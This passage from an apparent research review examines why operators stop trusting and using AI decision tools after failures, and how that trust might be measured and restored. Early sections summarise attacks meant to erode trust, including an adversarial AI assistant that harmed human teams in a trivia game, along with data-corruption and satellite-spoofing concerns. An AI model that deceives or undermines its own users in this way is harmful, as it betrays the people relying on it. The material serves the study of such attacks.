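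### Distrust that does not end reliance

The third step assumes that people stop relying on a tool they distrust. Many do, but most of the unsure participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable. Professionals may also have to obey a warning they doubt. Three of the pilots in the simulator suspected that the collision warnings were false but followed them because they thought it riskier to turn the system down. According to an FAA presentation on false satellite signals, a pilot who doubts an alert must either ignore it or carry out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre, and the first principle of the training is to trust the instruments.

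The fourth step holds only while the distrust lasts. In Fan and colleagues' computer simulation of a person working with an AI, reliance recovered after the AI had performed well for a while, so a later attack could succeed. Consistent with this, *Learning to Lie* reports that an adversarial AI assistant that took account of its teammates' changing trust could still harm teams of three real people in a trivia game.

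### When disuse is the aim

If all four steps hold, the operators end up working without the tool. The attack has then succeeded if the attacker wanted to deprive them of the tool, but failed if he wanted them to act on wrong answers.

As with any disuse, the harm depends on how well the operators manage alone. In the main simulation by Fan and colleagues, the person is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. They chose these figures cautiously, because people still judge better than AI in tasks such as driving. But a person who is better than her tool loses nothing by abandoning it. Many organisations, though, buy a tool because they expect it to be better than their staff, at least at part of the job.

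The table below compares the two situations using illustrative figures. It assumes that an attack makes the first ten of 100 answers wrong and then ends, after which the tool performs as well as it did before.

| What the operator does | Attacked answers she accepts | Total errors if the tool is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% | Total errors if the tool is right 80% of the time and she is right 90% |
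|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool; no attack | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Follows the tool throughout the attack and after it | 10 | 14.5 | 28 |
| Gives up the tool after two bad answers | 2 | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Gives it up after two, and returns when the attack ends | 2 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

With the better tool, the operator who stops using it accepts only two of the attacker's ten wrong answers, but she makes more errors in total than the operator who noticed nothing. Nearly all of these errors are her own mistakes, in cases the tool would mostly have got right. With the worse tool, she makes fewer errors than if the attack had never happened.

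Fan and colleagues also ran the simulation with less accurate people, and the attacks did more damage. They take this as a sign of how much reliable human oversight matters. Much of the extra damage can also be read as a result of disuse, because in their simplified model the person's own accuracy affects a decision only when she has stopped trusting the AI.

Lu, Li and colleagues studied attacks meant to reduce people's trust in an AI in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023). Their 225 participants identified birds in photographs with help from an AI that was normally right 96 per cent of the time. The researchers made it answer wrongly on 5 of the first 16 pictures, then measured how often people agreed with it on 10 more, all of which it identified correctly.

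Some groups agreed with these correct answers significantly less often than others, depending on which earlier pictures the AI had got wrong. Those errors had therefore changed how people used a tool that was now always right. The effect was small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation between people, and the difference in reported trust fell just short of statistical significance. Lu and colleagues also exposed every group to errors, so the experiment cannot show how much the errors reduced people's use of the tool compared with no errors.

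Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief, asked at a panel what the service was doing to defend its algorithms and training data. The magazine warns that confidence in the AI's advice would disappear if hackers could corrupt the data.

In civil aviation, the loss of trust is mostly a side effect. Armed forces broadcast false satellite signals to mislead drones and missiles, and passing airliners pick them up. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026), Hunt cites an estimate that interference with satellite navigation affects about 900 flights a day. The interference can trigger a "pull up" warning from an aircraft's terrain warning system when the aircraft is at a safe height, and one pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to silence the alarm. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft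 and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, warns that false alarms have a lasting effect on trust. A pilot who has had one may be tempted to disregard a similar warning that is real.

The federation's warning is plausible and fits the simulator results, but it is the judgment of experienced pilots, and the leaflet contains no measurements of trust. Some of the distrust is justified. According to a working group whose findings appear on the website of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the terrain warning system does not work properly after an aircraft has received false signals, even once the true signals return. IFALPA adds that the effects can last into the aircraft's next flight. The crew may be unable to tell when the system is sound again, so their caution may continue past that point and become disuse.

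### Reporting lost use

Robustness tests that record only wrong outputs don't measure whether operators still trust the tool. The robustness ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use returns to 1 once an attack has ended and the tool has recovered, even if no one uses the tool anymore.

Testers could also report the share of the tool's correct answers that operators accept after an attack, divided by the share they accepted before. The figure should cover only correct answers, because rejecting a wrong one is good judgment. For a warning system, testers could start by counting how many operators still have it switched on. By the end of the simulator scenarios, 18 of the 30 pilots still had the terrain warnings on, and only 4 had left the collision warnings at their full setting.

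The second figure matters most when an organisation chooses a defence. Training staff to be suspicious should reduce the number of wrong answers they accept, so a test that counted only those errors would show an improvement. Some of the pilots in the study by Smith and colleagues thought simulator training for such attacks would be useful, but warned that it could teach pilots to ignore or distrust their own systems.

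## What restores use after a failure

Repairing a tool does not by itself bring its operators back, as Nourani and colleagues found with insect experts. Researchers have therefore tested changing what a tool shows and what operators are allowed to do with its answers. Most of these experiments use people who are new to the tool, so they are better evidence of what makes people accept an imperfect tool than of what makes them return to one they have abandoned.

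### Showing confidence case by case

A confidence figure for each answer can help an operator decide when to follow a tool and when to rely on her own judgment. Suppose the tool is right in 95 per cent of one half of its cases and 65 per cent of the other, while she alone would be right in 75 per cent of each. If the confidence figure shows which half a case belongs to, she can follow the tool in the first half, decide for herself in the second, and be right in 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85 per cent of all cases. An error marked as low confidence also gives her less reason to distrust the tool's other answers.

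McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. The aid, a neural network, helped them detect and handle ice forming on the aircraft during 28 simulated approaches. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working. This is useful with a brittle tool because a pilot who has followed bad advice may still have time to recover.

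The display does harm if the confidence is wrong. If it swapped the two halves in the example above, the operator would follow the tool where it is weak and overrule it where it is strong, and would be right in only 70 per cent of cases. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, note that confidence displays have repeatedly improved people's reliance on AI, but that well-calibrated confidence is often hard to achieve. It is probably hardest in unfamiliar conditions, where the developers had no cases to check it against.

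Trust distorts decisions even when a tool states its confidence accurately. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) asked doctors to diagnose written cases with a simulated AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

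In another version, laypeople answered science questions with an overconfident AI, which was right about 80 per cent of the time when it showed 95 per cent confidence. This version produced the most cases of low trust, perhaps partly because the AI was also less accurate overall than the well-calibrated one (64 against 71 per cent).

### Letting operators adjust the output

People may accept a tool that makes mistakes if they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast American high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 per cent of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent of those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

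In a second study, with 816 people, participants apparently wanted some control over the model's forecasts but did not need much. When they could change the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent chose the model. The share was also 71 per cent with a limit of 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. It was 47 per cent when they could change nothing.

In both studies, people chose before they had seen the model make mistakes. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model's help, learnt how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80 per cent of each group used the model again in some way, most often with adjustments. Because everyone could choose an adjustable version in the second round, the study does not show how many people would have abandoned a model they could not adjust.

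In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who had to choose between the model and their own predictions, 73.9 per cent chose the model if they could adjust it and 51.1 per cent if they could not. Graphs of how the model worked made no significant difference.

Adjustments can make a good forecast worse. These were the average errors in the second round of the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues:

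| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

People chose their own methods, so the rows may compare different kinds of people. But the researchers randomly assigned who would be offered free or limited adjustment, and people offered the limited version made smaller errors. In the bicycle study, people who could adjust freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, while the model was off by about 80. Still, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

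Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people the student forecasting task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. Letting participants adjust the recommendations raised the share choosing the algorithm by 7 percentage points, from 66 per cent, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they made smaller changes. They received no feedback during the task.

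A limit on adjustments prevents the worst corrections, but it also prevents an operator from correcting a large error. If the ward software estimates a 5 per cent risk for a teenager who is about to collapse, letting the nurse raise it to 15 per cent is little help. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not improve forecasts when people have important information that the model lacks.

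Adjusting forecasts also takes time. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), case studies of companies suggest that the effect on accuracy varies widely and that many hours of work often bring a small gain. But accuracy may not be the right measure of whether those hours were worthwhile. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, which reports a large field experiment, supports the view that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits.

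### Explaining an error or apologising for it

After a colleague makes a mistake, an apology can show that she recognises it, and an explanation can show whether it is likely to happen again. *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) tested similar responses from a chatbot that had misunderstood its user or failed to understand at all. Apologising, explaining that particular error and offering a set of alternative options each raised trust compared with no response, but asking the user questions did not.

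The average effect across studies is much smaller. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments on robots, with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall benefit over doing nothing was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful." People may respond differently to a robot than to a risk score on a screen, but there is no obvious reason to expect an apology shown with a score to work better.

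If an apology worked well, it could restore trust while the fault remained, much as explanations raised unwarranted trust in Dzindolet and colleagues' soldier detector. An explanation is more useful if it helps the operator predict the next error. If the nurse learns that a score was too low because a blood result was missing, she can check for missing results in future, which an apology alone would not help her do.

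### Adapting to the operator's current trust

Srinivasan and Thomason varied the help people got according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Participants worked through 30 cases. In each, they decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learnt the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the next answer came with an explanation in its favour. If it was above 8, the next answer came with reasons why it might be wrong. People would thus consider the case against their inclination before accepting or rejecting the answer.

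This reduced both kinds of error among doctors and laypeople in experiments with a simulated AI. The researchers then tested it with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, using 30 people in each group. The figures below cover cases where the person and the model disagreed at first.

| Outcome | Answer and confidence only | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: rejected a correct answer | 65.1% | 44.4% |
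| High trust: accepted a wrong answer | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust: final decision correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Giving everyone supporting explanations all the time was less effective and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who constantly see explanations also see many misleading ones, and stop believing them. They also found that making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing a false ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

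The method would be hard to use on a ward because it needs a trust rating after every case, and because participants learnt the correct answer immediately, whereas most operators do not. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the record of cases instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of their methods detected very high or very low trust well.

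The fixed thresholds also treat high trust as a mistake. If a tool is right 99 per cent of the time, a trust rating of 9 is reasonable, and showing an operator arguments against the tool's answers could lead them to reject correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future work compare trust with the tool's true accuracy. They also warn that developers could use such a system to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the AI is estimating their trust.

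### Supporting the operator's reasoning

A tool can also help an operator reach a decision without recommending one. People who see a recommendation first tend to reason backwards from it, looking for objections, and may overlook whatever the tool leaves out, as happened with the Flight Planning Testbed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in a simulated process, and incorrect AI support affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it before forming their own.

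Zhang and colleagues built a tool to help pilots choose another airport when they cannot reach their destination. One version recommended up to three airports after an emergency began. Another highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, without recommending any, so that pilots could have a plan ready. A third highlighted problems during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency, and a fourth showed a table of facts without AI. Eight professional pilots used each version in a simulator.

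In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the tool favoured Hanover. It did not account for the other aircraft diverting from Hamburg, which would soon fill Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
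| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group with the plain table. The evidence that hints solve the problem is weaker, because a gap as wide as six pilots against three would occur in that direction about one time in six even if hints made no difference. The hints also created their own bias. They marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

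Leaving out recommendations did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots with hints alone decided 99 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, and pilots with recommendations alone were 85 seconds faster. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots who had both were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Many of them had already picked an airport for an urgent landing and used the recommendation to confirm it. This helped less when Hamburg closed, because the pilots had planned for an emergency that required landing quickly.

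All the pilots who discussed the hints accepted them, but only 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. This suggests that hints might be easier to reintroduce after a failure, but the pilots gave their views after a single session of about 90 minutes.

### Showing uncertainty to gig drivers

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 51 drivers for ride and delivery companies such as Uber and DoorDash, in four American cities, who used a tool in their own work. The tool recommended working hours and estimated what a driver would earn in them. Participants were meant to use it on seven days within two weeks, and 33 completed all seven.

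Showing an estimate as a range can prepare a driver for a bad day, so that low earnings don't necessarily look like an error. Researchers compared four ways of showing the estimates. The ranges ran from a pessimistic figure to an optimistic one, and the hedged version described the estimates as what a driver would earn "on average". They measured reliance by whether drivers intended to maintain or increase their use and completed the next day's survey.

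| Estimates shown | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Daily trust, adjusted | Reliance compared with the first version, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly and hourly averages | 3.34 | 3.16 | – |
| Daily and hourly averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 27 points higher |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 18 points higher |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 27 points higher |

Ranges significantly raised trust before use, but by the end trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Daily estimates and hedged ranges significantly raised reliance without raising trust. Drivers were more likely to keep using the tool when they felt they had earned at least as much as it estimated, even after the researchers accounted for drivers' trust. This fits Bhattacherjee's theory of continued use.

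These differences could still be due to chance. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and the researchers compared six pairs of versions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Their measure of reliance also partly reflects willingness to answer paid surveys. Three of the drivers interviewed did not read the ranges as intended. They focused on the optimistic figure, which could lead to disappointment, and one of them lost trust partly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low to be believable.

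### Notices, training and a fallback

Hospitals and companies can take simpler measures, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. If the developer cannot retrain a tool to stay compatible with its old version, operators at least need to know what has changed. The results of Solomon and colleagues suggest that a notice showing a few cases where the two versions differ most would be more useful than one announcing higher accuracy.

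An organisation can also publish the tool's record alongside that of its staff, which might make one memorable error count for less. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2024) reports that showing people the accuracy of both judgmental and algorithmic forecasts can eliminate the effects of feedback on which they prefer.

Training operators on a tool's weak spots seems sensible, but a general warning may not be enough. The pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues knew the AI considered only the table, yet six of the eight who saw only recommendations overlooked the traffic. Several pilots suggested the tool could point out criteria they might have forgotten. A reminder during the decision might work better than a warning beforehand, but the researchers did not test one.

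The best practical example of a tool returning to use is Ericsson's TRR. The company revived it by limiting it to reports where its confidence was high and leaving the rest to people. Such a fallback depends on confidence scores that fall when the tool is outside its range, and a brittle tool may not have them. Where the limits are known, a fixed rule can avoid that problem. For example, the ward software could give no score for anyone under 18. A fallback also needs somebody nearby to take the cases the tool doesn't handle, which was a problem at the Thai eye clinics.

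### Higher trust and better calibrated trust

A remedy can raise an operator's trust in a tool by making her accept more of its answers, right or wrong. It improves the calibration of that trust if she accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

| What the operator does | Her correct decisions if the tool is right in 60 | Her correct decisions if the tool is right in 30 |
|---|---|---|
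| Accepts half its answers, right or wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts 70% of its answers, right or wrong | 54 | 42 |
| Accepts 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones | 70 | 70 |

An apology that moved her from the first row to the second would help a little if the tool were sound but would do harm if the fault remained. Experiments that measure only how much people trust a machine after an apology cannot distinguish the second row from the third.

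The icing display improved calibration, since pilots who saw it estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and had fewer stalls. Adapting help to people's trust moved their decisions towards the third row, though their general opinion of the AI may have stayed as inaccurate as before. The gig drivers' hedged estimates did neither, because reliance rose but trust did not, and the study did not measure whether the drivers relied on the better recommendations.

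Letting people adjust a tool's output mainly increases their use of it. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that permission to make small changes raised the share of people who chose the model's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. People seem to value the control itself, whatever the source of the forecast. This control improved results in the student task because the model forecast better than most of its users. With a worse model, the same permission to change each forecast by two percentiles would have led people to follow its errors.

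## How research could measure these effects

To find out whether failures cause abandonment by lowering trust, researchers would have to record failures, trust, reliance and continued use for the same people over weeks or months. Most experiments on remedies were too short for this, and studies of deployed tools seldom record what operators thought of a tool before they stopped using it.

### What studies measure now

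*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) examines how researchers measure trust in AI advice when the stakes are high or the evidence conflicts. The studies it covers mostly treated trust as an attitude people report, or as a predictor of whether they would adopt a tool. Few measured how much people relied on a tool after its performance got worse. Only one, by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, deliberately introduced AI errors, and in that study reliance fell less than trust ratings did.

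The review covers only six studies, so it cannot show how common the gap is. Several experiments described earlier, including those by Jones and colleagues, did measure behaviour after errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Few of these experiments tracked how reliance changed over time, and 20 of the 22 used laypeople. There is therefore less evidence about how professionals behave over long periods than about behaviour in general.

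Some researchers ask about future use instead of observing it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) had people rate how likely they would be to consult an adviser again, and used the ratings as a proxy for behaviour. This proxy can be wrong, because a busy operator may intend to keep using a tool but never open it again.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular trust questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements about an automated system, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven express trust and five express distrust. Researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 2 becomes 6, and average all 12 into one score.

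Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the practice of combining trust and distrust into a single score. Their 1,485 participants watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. A single score fitted the answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. The correlation between the two was −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95, which would make them nearly exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

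An operator who has no opinion yet and one who has seen failures can get the same score when trust and distrust are combined. Suppose a new nurse gives the ward's deterioration software an average of 2 on the trust statements and 2 on the distrust statements. With the distrust ratings reversed, her combined score is (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) ÷ 12, or 3.7. An experienced nurse who trusts the software for adults but not for teenagers gives it 4 for trust and 4.8 for distrust, so her combined score is (7 × 4 + 5 × 3.2) ÷ 12, also 3.7.

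*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two groups of statements, but its researchers warn that the split may be a side effect of wording some statements negatively. They consider the full questionnaire a valid measure of trust. For studies that need to measure trust repeatedly, they also produced a three-statement version, which covers whether people feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. None of the three statements mentions integrity, yet scores fell when people read about an assistant that treated its users unfairly.

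People in those studies read descriptions of AI systems and said whether they would use them. In the first two studies, models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in their stated intentions. Trust explains much less of what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with following an AI's recommendations, which corresponds to about 18 per cent of the variation.

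Averaging can make the connection between trust and reliance look much closer than it is in individual decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason took the cases where a person and the AI disagreed, grouped them by the person's latest trust rating, and calculated how often people in each group switched to the AI's answer. The correlation between trust rating and switching rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so these figures describe a trend across trust levels, not how well a trust rating predicts one operator's next decision.

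Trust questionnaires may also differ in what they measure. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues with a later one by Chancey and colleagues and found that each measured a separate kind of trust. Researchers who switched questionnaires halfway through a study could therefore mistake a difference between the questionnaires for a change in participants' trust.

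### Measures of reliance

Experiments on reliance usually ask for an answer, show the tool's advice and then ask for a final answer. Suppose a doctor does this for 100 yes-or-no cases:

| Doctor's first answer | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 |

She and the tool disagree in 30 cases, the 20 where only the tool is right and the 10 where only she is. She switches to the tool's answer in 15 of the 20 and 4 of the 10, and otherwise keeps her own. The usual measures of her reliance are:

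| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the tool's ÷ all cases | 89 ÷ 100 = 89% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the tool's answer ÷ disagreements | 19 ÷ 30 = 63% |
| Over-reliance | Switches to a wrong answer ÷ disagreements where the tool is wrong | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | Refusals of a right answer ÷ disagreements where the tool is right | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

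Agreement is high mainly because the doctor and the tool initially gave the same answer in 70 cases. The switch rate excludes those cases, but it counts good and bad switches alike.

The last two measures separate good switches from bad ones, but researchers define them differently. Some divide by all the cases where the tool is wrong, which would put this doctor's over-reliance at 14 ÷ 20, or 70 per cent. She would have made ten of those 14 errors without the tool. Two studies could therefore report 40 and 70 per cent for the same behaviour.

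*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures by Schemmer and colleagues that count only cases where following the tool's advice would change whether the user's answer is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's initially wrong answers that she corrects when the tool is right. For example, if she corrects 15 of 20, it is 75 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially right answers that she keeps when the tool is wrong. If she keeps 6 of 10, it is 60 per cent.

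Researchers can use the weight of advice for numerical estimates, as Ahn and colleagues did. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the switch rate cannot be extended to such estimates. The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the tool's, so it is undefined when those two are equal and erratic when they are close. If a nurse estimates a risk of 20 per cent, the tool says 21 and she settles on 23, the weight is 3, even though her estimate has hardly changed.

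All of these measures require knowing the operator's answer before she sees the tool's advice, which she seldom records at work. Requiring her to write it down could change how she uses the tool, since people judge advice differently when they have worked on a problem first.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out a contradiction in the usual definitions of reliance. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers count the errors, most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on it too much.

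Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how much a person relies on the AI from how well she chooses when to rely on it. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. Suppose the doctor disagrees with the tool in 30 cases, of which 18 are familiar and 12 unfamiliar. The tool is right in 16 of the familiar cases and 4 of the unfamiliar ones. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the best policy is to follow the tool in the familiar cases and overrule it in the unfamiliar ones. This policy follows the tool 60 per cent of the time and gives 16 + 8 = 24 right answers.

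The doctor follows the tool 63 per cent of the time, almost exactly the ideal amount, but she gets only 21 answers right. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool as often as she does would average 23.7. Relying on the tool too much therefore accounts for only 0.3 of her three lost answers. She loses the other 2.7 by following the tool in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

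This distinction would help researchers detect the harm from an update that changes which cases a tool gets wrong. An operator who kept her old habits might accept the same share of answers as before, so her switch rate would not change, but her discrimination loss would rise.

### Override logs and the date of last use

Many hospitals already log how clinicians respond to alerts. Researchers can use these logs to calculate the override rate, which is the number of alerts clinicians dismiss divided by the number they receive. The logs cover every working day and take no extra effort to collect, but the override rate does not show whether the dismissals were right. To find out, reviewers have to check a sample of dismissed and accepted alerts against what happened to the patients.

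The basic measure of continued use is the time from an operator's first use of a tool to her last. A gap in use may only mean that she was on holiday or had no suitable cases, so a study needs a rule for deciding when she has stopped. It could count her as having stopped if she goes four working weeks without consulting the tool despite having suitable cases, and date the stop from her last use. The researchers would have to log every case in which she could have used the tool and whether she did. They should also repeat the analysis with limits of two and eight weeks to check whether the result depends on the limit.

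Researchers can use the date of last use to tell when an operator stopped using a tool, but not why. They also need to measure reliance, because an operator may open the tool every morning and ignore it.

### Tracking trust during use

A questionnaire at the end of a study cannot show when trust changed. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates a person's trust at every step and compares it with an estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot is. (The name stands for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust.) Both estimates run from 0 to 1, and the program calculates

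gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness

If the gap is larger than a set threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, the program warns the user to check the output carefully. If trust falls short by more than the threshold, the program tells the user that the system generally performs well.

The trust estimate is based on a questionnaire that the user fills in after each response. The user accepts or rejects the response and gives four ratings, including how reliable and how predictable the output seems. The decision to accept or reject counts for about 85 per cent of the combined evidence, and the ratings make up the rest. A hidden observer supplies the evidence for the other estimate. The observer plants faults by changing the language model's instructions, and records each fault or correction and its severity before the user sees the response.

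Fifteen people used the chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks, in a total of 144 steps. In one legal session, a planted fault lowered the machine's score from 0.73 to 0.49 while the user's estimated trust stayed at 0.88. Her estimated trust fell to 0.65 in the next logged step, after she had read and rated the faulty response. Across all sessions, 16 of the 25 faults left the trust estimate unchanged. The users may have missed or forgiven those faults, or the estimate may be too insensitive to register a change.

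The program also diagnosed too little trust before each of the 15 sessions began. It set the machine's starting score at 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, while users' starting trust averaged 0.66. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting score should be based on performance on the specific task. They regard the study as a test of their design and do not generalise from it to other users.

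CRiDiT's trust estimate depends mostly on whether people accept the output, so it largely measures reliance. A researcher studying abandonment who used it to test whether trust predicts reliance would partly be using reliance to predict itself. Future studies could keep the step-by-step log and the planted faults but store the ratings separately from the decisions.

### An experiment with equal accuracy

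An experiment could isolate the effect of brittleness by giving people tools that are equally accurate but fail in different ways. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Its 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

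Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and a participant paid it and used the AI only if her bid was at least as high. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

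In the target-search experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, by contrast, errors on easy trials lowered trust more. The results may differ because the errors in both of Anthis and colleagues' conditions followed an easy-to-see pattern, so neither condition made the AI hard to predict. The researchers suggest that future experiments vary how easily people can learn the pattern. Their experiment also hid the results of the later attempts until the end, so it could not show whether people stop using a tool as they gain experience with it.

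A fuller experiment could use 120 cases of four kinds, 30 of each, one of which is missing from the tool's training data. Every version of the tool would be right in 96 cases and wrong in 24:

| Version | Where the 24 errors fall |
|---|---|
| Scattered | At random over all 120 cases |
| Clustered | 18 in the 30 unfamiliar cases, 6 in the other 90 |
| Inconsistent | At random; two runs of the tool give different answers in 24 cases |
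| Updated | As in the clustered version up to case 60, then mostly in a kind of case the tool used to get right |

Every block of 20 cases would contain four errors, because early errors can do more damage than late ones. The researchers would also choose cases so that people working without the tool do equally well on the cases each version gets wrong. Otherwise one version might lose trust simply because its errors were easier to spot.

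Participants with any version of the tool would see two runs for each case, and the first would count as the tool's answer. In the inconsistent version, the two runs would be equally accurate overall, and where they differed, each would be right half the time. A participant who noticed this could decide those cases herself, so lower reliance in this group might not be a mistake. The updated version would be identical to the clustered one for the first 60 cases, so the update would explain any later difference between those two groups.

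Half the participants with each version would learn the correct answer after every case and half would not, which makes eight groups. Jones and colleagues found that people need such feedback to tell a good adviser from a bad one. If that holds here, participants without feedback should treat the scattered, clustered and updated versions about the same, but they would still notice the inconsistent version's weakness.

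Participants could skip the tool in any case, switch it off, and switch it on again. Each use must carry a fee, because nobody has a reason to give up a free tool. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and a participant working alone is right 70 per cent of the time. Following a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time then earns an extra cent per case on average. If each use costs half a cent, the tool is still worth consulting, so a participant who permanently gives up the scattered version loses money. The best way to use the clustered version is to consult it in the 90 familiar cases and ignore it in the other 30. This would give an average of 105 right answers, 84 with the tool and 21 without it, compared with 96 for following the tool throughout.

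The researchers would record each participant's last use of the tool, the switch rate and the discrimination loss. They would measure trust with the three-statement questionnaire after each block of 20 cases. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) warn in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that repeated questionnaires can make validity problems worse. A random half of each group could therefore answer only at the end, to show whether the repeated questions had changed how people behaved.

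An experiment like this needs many people. Suppose that, with feedback, 20 per cent stop using the scattered version and 35 per cent stop using the clustered one, while without feedback 20 per cent stop using either. The study would need about 250 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect of feedback. Researchers can recruit that many members of the public online, but not that many radiologists. Adding a group whose tool never erred would show how many people stop simply because they find the tool tedious.

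### A field study of continued use

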